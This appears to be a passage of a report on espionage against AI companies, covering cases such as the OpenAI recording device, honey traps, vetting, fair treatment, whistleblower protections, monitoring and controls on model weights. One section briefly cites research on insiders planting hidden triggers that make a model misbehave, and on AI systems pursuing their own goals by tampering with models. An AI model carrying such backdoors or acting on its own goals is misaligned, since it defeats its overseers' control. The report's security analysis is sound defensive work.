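The clearest case of a foreign state using an employee of an American technology company is that of Ahmad Abouammo, who managed Twitter's relations with prominent users in the Middle East. Prosecutors said he gave Saudi Arabia private information about critics of its monarchy in exchange for hundreds of thousands of dollars. A jury convicted him in 2022, and a judge sentenced him to 42 months in prison, according to a *Wall Street Journal* article republished by Mint. Prosecutors also charged Ali Alzabarah, a Twitter engineer who had left for Saudi Arabia.

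A Saudi official had given Abouammo an expensive watch before the larger payments began. Such a gift could flatter someone as well as enrich him, and it is a clear example of reciprocation, one of Burkett's principles of influence. But the prosecution's case was based on payment, not on any complaint about Twitter. The Saudis also wanted users' personal details, which many ordinary employees could look up. Few people at an AI company can copy the weights of its best model, so an intelligence service that wants the weights has far fewer people to choose from and may have to work with whatever motives they have.

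### The recording device at OpenAI

Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer, joined OpenAI's product team in July 2025. On 30 September 2026, staff found a recording device wrapped in toilet paper behind a television in an executive conference room. The Insider's *Инженера OpenAI обвинили в установке прослушки в переговорной руководства компании*, citing the BBC, reports that cameras filmed him returning to check it on 5 October. Security staff then found a second, similar device in an unattended bag that contained his wallet and identity card. The FBI arrested him in October, and OpenAI dismissed him.

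Prosecutors say his laptop held more than 160 hours of recordings, including dozens of meetings from three weeks in September. They say that many of these touched on possible trade secrets and that he uploaded some to Dropbox (Engadget, *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*). OpenAI says it has found no sign that he accessed source code, model weights or customer data.

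The alleged link to Saudi Arabia rests on Alfozan's contacts and searches. Prosecutors say that he asked OpenAI's own software about the company's meetings with the Saudi communications ministry and with Humain, an AI company backed by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, and that he was in touch with the communications minister. Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, citing the *Financial Times*, adds that the minister attended a round table Alfozan hosted in San Francisco. Alfozan was OpenAI's only Saudi employee and often took part in events connecting Silicon Valley and the kingdom, so some contact with officials would not be surprising. Prosecutors also say a member of the Saudi military paid for Alfozan's wife and son to fly out of the country a few days after his arrest.

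The only charge against Alfozan concerns using a device to intercept conversations and carries up to five years in prison. Prosecutors have not charged him with stealing trade secrets or acting as a foreign agent. He has pleaded not guilty. His lawyers describe him as an over-curious tinkerer and say the government has produced no evidence that he worked for Saudi intelligence. A judge released him on a $1 million bond in November, and the trial is expected in January, according to The National's *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond* (2026).

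None of the published allegations is about how OpenAI treated him. The trial may show what he did but not why, and until then nobody outside the case has a sound basis for saying what his motive was.

### Two grievances according to the Chinese authorities

In April 2016 Chinese state television announced that a court had sentenced Huang Yu to death for selling secrets. Huang was a computer technician from Sichuan who had worked at an institute that handled cryptography. According to the official account, he performed badly, lost his job and resented it, then left a message online offering his services to a foreign intelligence agency. Over about a decade he sold it more than 150,000 classified documents for roughly $700,000. When he had no more documents of his own to sell, he took material from his wife and brother-in-law, who also worked with secrets.

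The Ministry of State Security told a similar story in March 2025 about an engineer it named only as Liu. He felt his research institute had treated him unfairly and copied a large amount of classified material before he resigned. He then lost money on investments and contacted a foreign intelligence agency, which bought the material cheaply and cut off contact with him. Liu travelled abroad to look for other buyers. A court sentenced him to death as well.

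Huang's story closely resembles that of Edward Lee Howard, the dismissed CIA trainee, and Liu's mixture of resentment and debt resembles the American cases in Herbig's files. If the accounts are true, they are good evidence that grievance can turn technical staff into spies under a political system very different from America's. But they don't show that handlers find aggrieved people and win them over, since both men made the first approach, and the agency in Liu's case apparently took no interest in his feelings once it had his documents.

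But outsiders can't check either account, because the authorities released them as public warnings without naming the foreign service or publishing the evidence. A government that wants to discourage spying has reason to portray spies as bitter failures who ended up with nothing, and much less reason to publicise the case of an admired scientist who spied out of conviction. Money also features in both stories, which makes it hard to tell how much the resentment mattered.

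### What the lack of a public case proves

The lack of a known AI case involving grievance proves very little, partly because so few cases involve a state. The public record doesn't yet contain a proven case of an AI company employee working for a foreign intelligence service. Suppose grievance played some part in 30 per cent of state-backed cases at AI companies, the same share that Herbig found among recent American spies. The chance that three unrelated cases would include no grievance is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 34 per cent. The absence of grievance would become surprising only after nine such cases, when the chance falls to about 4 per cent.

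Trade-secret cases, like the fraud cases in CERT's collection, can also leave out a real grievance, because prosecutors don't have to explain why the thief wanted the secrets. If Ding had spent years complaining about his managers, his complaints might never have come up in the case.

Some insiders are never caught, or are caught by luck. Ding uploaded files for almost a year without Google noticing, although it logged such transfers. When Google detected a later batch in December 2023, it accepted his signed statement that he had deleted everything. It searched his older activity and found the earlier uploads only after it learned about his Beijing presentation three weeks later. OpenAI staff came across the recording device during a routine check. A patient agent who memorised what he read, or who copied only files he needed for his job, would have left much less evidence.

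A company may also catch someone and say nothing. ByteDance confirmed its intern's dismissal only after rumours had spread. A company preparing to sell shares to the public, as OpenAI and Anthropic are, might prefer to dismiss a suspect quietly rather than tell investors that a foreign service had its secrets. Counterintelligence officers may also want the company to keep quiet so that they can watch the handler. But OpenAI told the FBI about the device, and Google cooperated with the prosecution of Ding. Some cases could be hidden because companies are reluctant to report them, but there is no good way to estimate how many.

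Smaller companies may have insider threats without knowing it. John Carlin, a former Justice Department official, told Axios in 2024 that some of the start-ups he had advised had not thought about insider threats. Any spying at those companies would be missing from the public record.

### Claims that spies are already inside

Researchers take the threat from insiders seriously, although there are few cases. Reese and colleagues warn that insiders could steal model weights, corrupt training data or plant hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) list four groups that might secretly tamper with advanced models: insiders, states, terrorist organisations and AI systems that pursue their own goals.

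Assessments of this kind reasonably list personal grievance among the motives of insiders, because it has moved a substantial minority of spies elsewhere. But such a list describes what could happen, and repeating it in several reports doesn't add evidence. Banerjee and Aarne illustrate their concerns with an imagined Chinese operation in 2028, in which spies trick employees into revealing their login details and so don't need to recruit anyone. This method also works on contented employees, so a spy service that can use it has less reason to spend months befriending an aggrieved one.

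AI companies' warnings to staff, at least as the *Wall Street Journal* describes them, concentrate on methods other than exploiting grievances. OpenAI has told staff that outsiders might offer them money, listen to them in cafes or try to seduce them. In one training scenario, a stranger with a child befriends an employee at a playground and begins asking about work. The employee has no particular complaint. This may reflect what OpenAI has learned from the authorities, or only what makes training memorable.

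Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, has said he is 90 per cent certain that spies have infiltrated the big AI laboratories, according to NDTV's *Sex, Spies and Silicon Valley*. Randy Watt, whose firm assesses companies' security, told the *Wall Street Journal*, "Catching one guy means there are half a dozen out there."

Coxon may well be right. Several governments want what these companies have, the companies have hired thousands of people quickly, and even the CIA, a well-protected intelligence agency, failed to notice Aldrich Ames for nine years. But Coxon trained models and did not hunt for spies, so his 90 per cent is an informed guess about how attractive and exposed the laboratories are. No published count supports Watt's ratio, and his firm sells protection against the danger he describes. Even if both men are right, the spies need not have had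 a grievance. They could have taken their jobs on an intelligence service's instructions, accepted money, or given in to threats against relatives at home.

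## What can AI companies do about it, and what makes it worse?

AI companies can limit what each employee can copy. These limits work whatever the spy's motive. Companies can also give employees fewer reasons to feel wronged. Fair treatment probably prevents some harm, though nobody has shown that it prevents espionage. A company that looked for resentful employees would mostly find innocent people, and the search could give them a real grievance.

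### What companies tell their staff

Current warnings to staff focus on strangers who are seductive or ask a lot of questions. Besides the spy at the playground, OpenAI's training includes a story about an American diplomat in Russia. Mint reports that a foreign intelligence service sent a blonde woman to his hotel room with champagne, then a redhead when he declined, and then a young man. OpenAI also tells employees to leave clothes with its logo at the office, use privacy screens on public transport and wipe their whiteboards in case a spy has recruited the cleaners. Anthropic and Google have given their staff similar warnings.

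The New York Times' *Silicon Valley's A.I. Giants Have Become Prize Targets for Spies* (December 2026), based on court records and interviews with more than 20 people, gives more examples. The Italian site Key4biz retells one in *Le trappole sessuali nella Silicon Valley sono un problema*. A woman approached an engineer from Google's AI division at a New York gym. She said she came from a town near his hometown and loved climbing, as he did. He turned down her invitation to dinner, met her again the next day near his hotel and reported her. Google's security team later told him she was very probably a spy.

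A member of that team said that suspected honey traps, in which someone uses romance or seduction to get secrets, had almost doubled in a year, and that many were aimed at AI staff. There may well have been more attempts, but people who have just had training about seduction are also more likely to report a friendly stranger.

None of these accounts mentions grievance. The closest is *矽谷籠罩間諜陰霾 AI大廠發出警告* in the Chinese-language newspaper World Journal, which relays experts' advice that spies exploit sex, money and the wish to be understood or listened to. Horace Frank, who once oversaw intelligence for the Los Angeles police, similarly lists sex, money, ego and ambition in the Los Angeles Times' *How China created a spy network in California. ‘They will try anything’* (2026).

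The emphasis on seduction partly reflects the news. In November 2026 a US technology executive admitted an affair with a woman whom US officials suspect of working for Chinese intelligence. According to IANS's *US AI firms face growing spy threat* (2026), he told members of Congress that he did not believe she was a spy, and China called the allegation unsubstantiated.

But friendship may work better than seduction because it puts fewer people on their guard. *Штучний інтелект спростив шпигунство за керівниками технологічних компаній* (2026), the Ukrainian site InternetUA's summary of a TechCrunch article, describes agents who pose as investors, headhunters or industry advisers and befriend their targets. Dickson Yeo and Tai-Shen Kuo both worked this way. An engineer who has learned to distrust romantic approaches may be unprepared for a consultant who says her manager undervalues her.

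A company could easily use that consultant as an example in its training. The trainer would have to describe the consultant's behaviour, such as an unusual interest in an employee's troubles at work, without suggesting that a colleague who complains is a risk.

### Who checks the staff

The companies are also hiring counterintelligence professionals. *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026) gives figures from the workforce tracker Revelio Labs. Anthropic hired 33 people for this work in 2026, up from 14 in 2025 and nine in 2024. OpenAI hired 22, up from nine, and Nvidia hired 16. Most of these jobs pay between $200,000 and $500,000. The totals depend on which jobs Revelio classes as counterintelligence, but the increase is large. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the head of Strider, a firm that sells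 intelligence on espionage threats, thinks foreign states now target big technology companies "in the same way" they target countries.

The US government has offered to help with vetting. In June 2026 President Trump issued a memorandum on AI and national security, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*. The law firm Crowell & Moring explains in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* that the memorandum gave the Pentagon, the energy department and the intelligence agencies 120 days to develop partnerships with "willing" companies. The agencies would help vet personnel, share intelligence about threats and run joint exercises to test the companies' defences. An agency may know that an applicant's business contact is an intelligence officer, which an ordinary background check would not find.

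The administration has disbanded a strike force that the justice and commerce departments set up to fight technology theft. Key4biz reports that the strike force had brought criminal charges in 25 cases by the end of 2024. The White House rejects the criticism and points to a 42 per cent rise in counterintelligence arrests in 2025.

Vetting at hiring can miss spies who become aggrieved later, as the Project Slammer interviews suggested. Aviv Nahum, whose start-up sells software for detecting insider risks, told Mint that a company that verifies a person's identity and then trusts everything he does can miss a threat that develops over time. Security specialists don't seem to rank vetting very high. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on consultations with more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and research. It recommends vetting suited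 to sensitive AI work, but does not include it among the ten most important areas.

### Fair treatment as a security measure

The best-known argument for treating staff well as a form of security is *The Critical Role of Positive Incentives for Reducing Insider Threats* (2016), by Andrew Moore, the psychologist Denise Rousseau and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University. It criticises most insider-threat programmes for relying on restricting, watching and punishing people, and argues that organisations should also give staff reasons to want to act in the employer's interest.

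Moore and colleagues looked at three such reasons: engagement with the job, connection with co-workers, and perceived organisational support, which is how much employees believe their employer values their work and cares about their well-being. They examined a few insider incidents in detail and surveyed about two dozen organisations that share information about insider threats. Organisations with more supportive practices tended to report less insider misbehaviour, and support seemed to matter more than engagement or connection with co-workers.

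This is weak evidence, and Moore and colleagues called their research exploratory. Two dozen organisations are too few to rule out other explanations. Having few incidents may also make it easier for an organisation to be generous, so generosity may not be what reduced the incidents. And most of the misbehaviour was presumably far less serious than espionage.

Larger studies support part of the argument. In a 2017 review of 558 studies, James Kurtessis and colleagues found that employees who felt supported were more committed to their employer and less likely to do things that harmed it. An earlier review by Linda Rhoades and Robert Eisenberger, covering more than 70 studies, found that fair treatment was more closely related to feeling supported than pay and working conditions were. Most of these studies are surveys, which are weak evidence of cause, because a person who already dislikes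 his employer may report both that it doesn't support him and that he takes long lunches. Greenberg's experiments on pay cuts are better evidence, but they concern petty theft.

In *Balancing Organizational Incentives to Counter Insider Threat* (2018), Moore, Rousseau and others argued for combining support with ordinary security, and hoped that an insider-threat team could become an advocate for the workforce. Carnegie Mellon's guide for organisations has since added positive incentives to its recommended practices, but no one has tested this advice by comparing espionage at supportive and unsupportive companies. Espionage is so rare that such a study may be impossible.

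Treating staff fairly is likely to be worthwhile for an AI company even if it never stops a spy, because it helps the company keep researchers whom rivals are trying to hire. It would probably not have stopped Linwei Ding, who wanted to run his own company, or Ahmad Abouammo, who took money.

### Rules for credit

A company can prevent many disputes over credit. At the beginning of a project, the team can write down who is likely to be an author, how it will decide the order of names and who will rule on disagreements. It can then keep a record of who proposed and tested each idea. If Ruth's company had done this, her manager would have found it harder to put his name at the top of the report on her discovery.

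Science journals use a standard list of 14 roles, called CRediT, which separates people who had the idea from those who wrote the software or supervised. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 similarly lists contributors under the parts of the project they worked on. The same kind of list would work in an internal report.

Complaints about authorship are common in science. Ana Marušić and colleagues pooled surveys from several disciplines in 2011 and found that about 29 per cent of researchers had experience of its misuse, either their own or other people's. There is much less evidence that written rules reduce disputes, and they can't remove honest disagreement between co-authors. But a researcher who loses under a rule she accepted beforehand has less reason to think someone cheated her.

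Credit earned inside a secretive company counts for little with future employers, so the company could agree with each departing researcher on a description of her work that she can show others. This would cost the company almost nothing and would help junior staff most.

### A hearing and a reason

People accept decisions more easily if they have had a chance to argue. Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley tested this with students in 1990, in *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice*. An experimenter set the students a work goal. Some could give their opinion beforehand, some only after the decision was final, and the rest not at all. Those who spoke beforehand thought the process fairest, but even those who spoke too late to change anything thought it fairer than those who had no say did.

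Letting people talk and then ignoring them is likely to fail with colleagues who have to go on working together. The students had no history with the experimenter, whereas a safety researcher whom the company has heard and overruled five times may take the sixth hearing as an insult.

A better practice is for someone who can change a decision to hear the objection before the decision is final, then answer it in writing. The answer should address the objection itself and name the person who decided. A full answer to Timnit Gebru's questions about Google's review of her paper might not have persuaded her, but she would have had less reason to suspect that Google's objections to the paper were a pretext. When managers can't give all their reasons, for instance because a contract is secret, they can at least explain that.

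### Dismissals and departures

How a company dismisses people affects what they do next. For *The Winding Road from Employee to Complainant* (2000), Lind, Greenberg and two colleagues interviewed 996 people in Ohio who had recently lost their jobs. Whether they considered suing depended strongly on how they thought their employer had treated them when it let them go. Suing is a poor stand-in for theft, since it is lawful and often justified, but it does show which dismissals leave people angry.

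A dismissal also carries a security risk, because some of the saboteurs in the Secret Service and CERT study still had working passwords after they left. The company therefore has to close a person's accounts immediately, which can feel like an accusation. It can soften this by doing the same to everyone who leaves and telling them so. A manager who knows the person can explain the reasons in private, allow time for questions and arrange for the return of personal files, and the company doesn't need to escort the person out in front of colleagues.

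Researchers at CERT reported in 2011 that many insiders who stole intellectual property took at least some of it within 30 days of leaving. A company can reasonably review the recent downloads of everyone who resigns. It should include people who seem cheerful, because someone with a new job to go to, like Anthony Levandowski, may not want to show any anger.

Companies can also stop making people give up money to keep their freedom to speak, as OpenAI did when it dropped its non-disparagement terms. Anthropic promised in the 2024 version of its safety policy not to use such terms to discourage staff from raising safety concerns publicly. Gagging clauses may also make former employees hesitate to tell the company's security team about a stranger's odd questions, because they are unsure what they are allowed to discuss.

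For the same reason, it helps to give every departing employee a named person to call. Few former employees will say anything as alarming as what Edward Lee Howard told the CIA, but many may receive a suspicious offer of consulting work. No good study has tested whether contact after departure prevents spying. Contact should be voluntary, because calling critics every month to ask how they feel is a form of surveillance.

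### Reporting an approach without blame

A company that wants employees to report early has to make it safe for them to do so. The Google engineer reported the woman from the gym before anything had happened, when it was easy. It would have been much harder a month later if he had been in love with her or had told her something about his work.

Amy Edmondson's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996) compared medication errors across eight hospital nursing units. She expected well-run units to have fewer errors, but they had more on record, apparently because their nurses were more willing to admit mistakes. A rise in reported approaches at an AI company may similarly be a good sign, because it may mean that staff are more willing to report them.

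American pilots who break a rule by accident can usually avoid a penalty if they report it within ten days to a confidential programme run by NASA. The protection doesn't cover crimes or deliberate violations. An AI company could similarly promise not to punish staff for being approached, or for an honest slip in conversation that they report promptly, though it couldn't sensibly extend the promise to someone who had sold a file.

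Some employees won't be able to see the problem themselves. Eric O'Neill, a former FBI counterintelligence operative, warns that by the time a security officer raises concerns, an executive "may already be emotionally invested and unwilling to listen". Ma reports that he advises companies to give other people a way to intervene when the boss won't listen. O'Neill's warning signs are a relationship that moves unusually fast, repeated questions about sensitive business, requests to meet influential colleagues and encouragement to keep secrets. These all concern the other person's behaviour, so nobody has to judge how happy the executive is at work to spot them.

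According to Key4biz, some companies have considered no longer sending single men to international conferences, because spies might seduce them. This is a much worse idea, because it is unfair and would teach single men that they may lose their next trip if they report a flirtation.

### Protected channels for safety concerns

Staff who believe their company is doing something dangerous need somewhere to take the evidence. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, protects one such route. It bars developers of the most advanced models from punishing certain employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law itself. These employees can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company who has authority over them or can investigate. A catastrophic risk is roughly one that could kill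 or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports, send monthly updates to whoever made the report, and pass reports to officers and directors at least once a quarter. This guarantees an answer of some kind, which many of the researchers who lost arguments say they never got.

But the law protects only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Ruth, who works on making training cheaper, might not qualify. California's general whistleblower law would still protect her if she reported a suspected crime or breach of regulations to the authorities or her superiors. Neither law gives her a general right to send company secrets to a journalist.

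A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would go further. Chuck Grassley, a Republican senator, introduced it in May 2025 with colleagues from both parties, and it had not come to a vote by the end of that year. It would protect employees and contractors who report violations of federal law or a failure to respond to a substantial danger to public safety, public health or national security. They could not sign these rights away in a contract, and those who won their cases could get their jobs back with double the lost pay.

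The bill would also protect people who report security weaknesses that could let someone, including a foreign entity, steal advanced AI. Leopold Aschenbrenner says OpenAI reprimanded and later dismissed him over a memo about such weaknesses, which OpenAI disputes. A company that punishes employees for such memos is likely to receive fewer of them and so know less about how a spy could get in.

AI companies' whistleblowing policies vary, and outsiders can't judge the unpublished ones. When the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, rated seven AI companies in July 2025, it found that only OpenAI had published its policy in full. Even a good policy works only if staff trust it. OpenAI had already published its policy when it dismissed three safety researchers, and Tomek Korbak says the dismissals made some colleagues afraid to speak up.

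Some evidence suggests that internal reporting channels help companies in general. *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), by Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch, uses the records of a firm that runs reporting hotlines. Companies whose staff used the hotlines more later faced fewer lawsuits and paid less to settle them. Nobody has tested whether the channels also make staff harder to recruit as spies.

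### When monitoring creates resentment

The main objection to looking for aggrieved insiders is that the search may create more of them. Companies can buy software to do the searching. Eric Shaw, who helped develop the critical path, also helped develop a program that scans employees' messages for language suggesting anger or victimhood. If an engineer learns that such software has flagged her complaint about her manager as a security matter, she has a new and stronger reason to feel aggrieved.

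In *Stripped of Agency* (2023), Chase Thiel and colleagues tested whether monitoring changes employees' behaviour. In a survey of more than 100 American employees, those whose employers monitored them were more likely to break rules, for example by taking unapproved breaks or stealing office equipment. This could be because employers monitor untrustworthy people more closely, so the researchers also ran an experiment. They gave 200 employees tasks on which they could cheat and told half of them that they were under electronic surveillance. That half cheated more, seemingly because they felt less responsible for their own conduct. The effect was weaker among people who thought their employer treated them fairly.

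Electronic monitoring is linked, on average, to slightly more harmful behaviour at work. Rudolf Siegel and colleagues combined 70 samples in 2022 and found a correlation of 0.09, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match. Monitoring also went with slightly more stress and slightly lower job satisfaction, and had no visible effect on performance. Daniel Ravid and colleagues reached similar conclusions about stress and performance in a 2023 review of 94 samples, and found that workers responded better to monitoring when it was open and less invasive.

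Monitoring can still reduce theft. *Cleaning House* (2015), by Lamar Pierce, Daniel Snow and Andrew McAfee, studied 392 American restaurants that installed software to detect theft by waiters. The losses the software could identify fell by about a fifth, and revenue rose by about 7 per cent. But the software looked for suspicious transactions, such as a bill that a waiter cancelled after the customer had paid, and didn't try to identify unhappy waiters. An AI company that logs who copies model weights is doing much the same thing. If it scans private messages for bitterness, the cheating experiment is probably the better guide.

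Monitoring opinions does particular harm at AI companies, because safety critics can look like security risks. They disagree with the leadership, keep evidence, talk to outsiders and may expect to leave. An insider-threat team that treats this behavior as a warning sign will watch the people whose job is to notice danger, and managers who want to silence a critic will find it easy to call that person a security risk.

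Governments have had the same difficulty. In 2014 Grassley told the Senate that he had asked the FBI how its insider-threat programme would distinguish whistleblowers from threats. An FBI official told Grassley's staff that whistleblowers would have to register so that the programme could avoid them. Grassley had never heard of such a requirement, and whistleblowers who need anonymity could hardly register.

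### Suspicion of Chinese staff

Suspicion can also fall on people because of where they or their parents were born. Some Trump administration officials see AI companies' employment of Chinese citizens as a national security weakness. In *Caught in the Crossfire* (2023), Yu Xie and colleagues studied the effects of similar suspicion at American universities. They surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent between December 2021 and March 2022, towards the end of the China Initiative, a justice department programme against Chinese economic espionage. Critics accused the programme of targeting academics by ethnicity.

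Of these scientists, 72 per cent did not feel safe as academic researchers, 42 per cent were afraid to conduct research and 61 per cent felt pressure to leave the United States. Yet 89 per cent wanted to contribute to American leadership in science and technology. Frightened people may have been more likely to answer the survey, so the true shares could be lower. University professors also differ from company engineers. But Xie and colleagues also used publication records, and found that more scientists of Chinese descent had been leaving the country and that departures rose after the initiative began in 2018.

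AI companies may be repeating the mistake. Victor Shih, who directs a centre for the study of China at the University of California, San Diego, told the Los Angeles Times that many Chinese employees of Californian companies feel targeted, and some complain that they have missed promotions because of suspicion. Being passed over for promotion is a recurring grievance in the espionage cases from Penkovsky to Moore. A company that withholds promotions to protect itself may therefore give loyal employees the grievance a handler would look for, though nearly all of them will stay loyal.

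Shih thinks security at these companies was far too lax and wants strict rules that ignore race and nationality. He fears that a "witch hunt" would drive innocent scientists to China, where they would help develop competing technology. American export controls, however, can restrict which foreign nationals may see certain technology. A company has to follow them, but it can explain that the restriction comes from the law and is not a judgement on the individual.

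### Controls that apply to everyone

Security officers can rightly argue that treating employees kindly is not enough. Nobody can read grievance reliably, so a company has to assume that any employee, even a contented one, might one day become a spy. Wilder points out that an unscrupulous intelligence service may even create a crisis in a target's life, for instance by running up his gambling debts or drawing him into a risky affair. Even a perfect measure of employees' moods could not predict a crisis that a handler arranges later.

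The base-rate calculation points the same way: it makes more sense to protect the secrets than to sort the staff. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report for the research organisation RAND, Sella Nevo and colleagues identified 38 ways to attack a model's weights and recommended keeping every copy on a small number of closely controlled systems that few people can reach. Several measures apply to all staff in the same way:

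- Access by need: a researcher can use a model for her experiments without being able to download its weights. Senior people lose unnecessary access too.
- Two-person approval: nobody can reach the weights directly unless a second person agrees. A spy would then have to deceive or recruit a colleague.
- Limits on outgoing data: weights are very large files, so a cap on how fast data can leave a secure network gives the company time to notice a theft.
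- Protected hardware: the computer decrypts the weights only inside a sealed part of the chip, where even an administrator can't read them. Gekker and colleagues include this and tamper-resistant modules for storing weights among their ten most important priorities.
- Logs of sensitive actions: the system records who copied what, and staff know that it does.

Anthropic said in May 2025 that its more than 100 security controls included two-person approval and limits on outgoing data. But its security standard at the time was not meant to stop sophisticated insiders who already had access to systems that process the weights, the small group a foreign intelligence service would most want to recruit.

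These controls are also much better at protecting weights than ideas. A researcher has to know her training method to improve it, and limits on outgoing data can't stop her from describing it in conversation. Strictly limiting which projects each employee can learn about would reduce what each person knows, but it would slow research and make it harder for colleagues to see who did what, which could lead to more disputes over credit. A company therefore depends more on its employees' goodwill to protect ideas.

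Logs are of little use if nobody reads them, as the Ding case showed. When an alert goes off, the investigator should ask the employee to explain the action that triggered it, such as an unusual transfer, before assuming a motive. If the employee may have been gathering evidence for a complaint, as Margaret Mitchell reportedly was at Google, someone outside the employee's chain of command should make the inquiry. Otherwise, the manager who is the subject of the complaint could use the inquiry against the employee.
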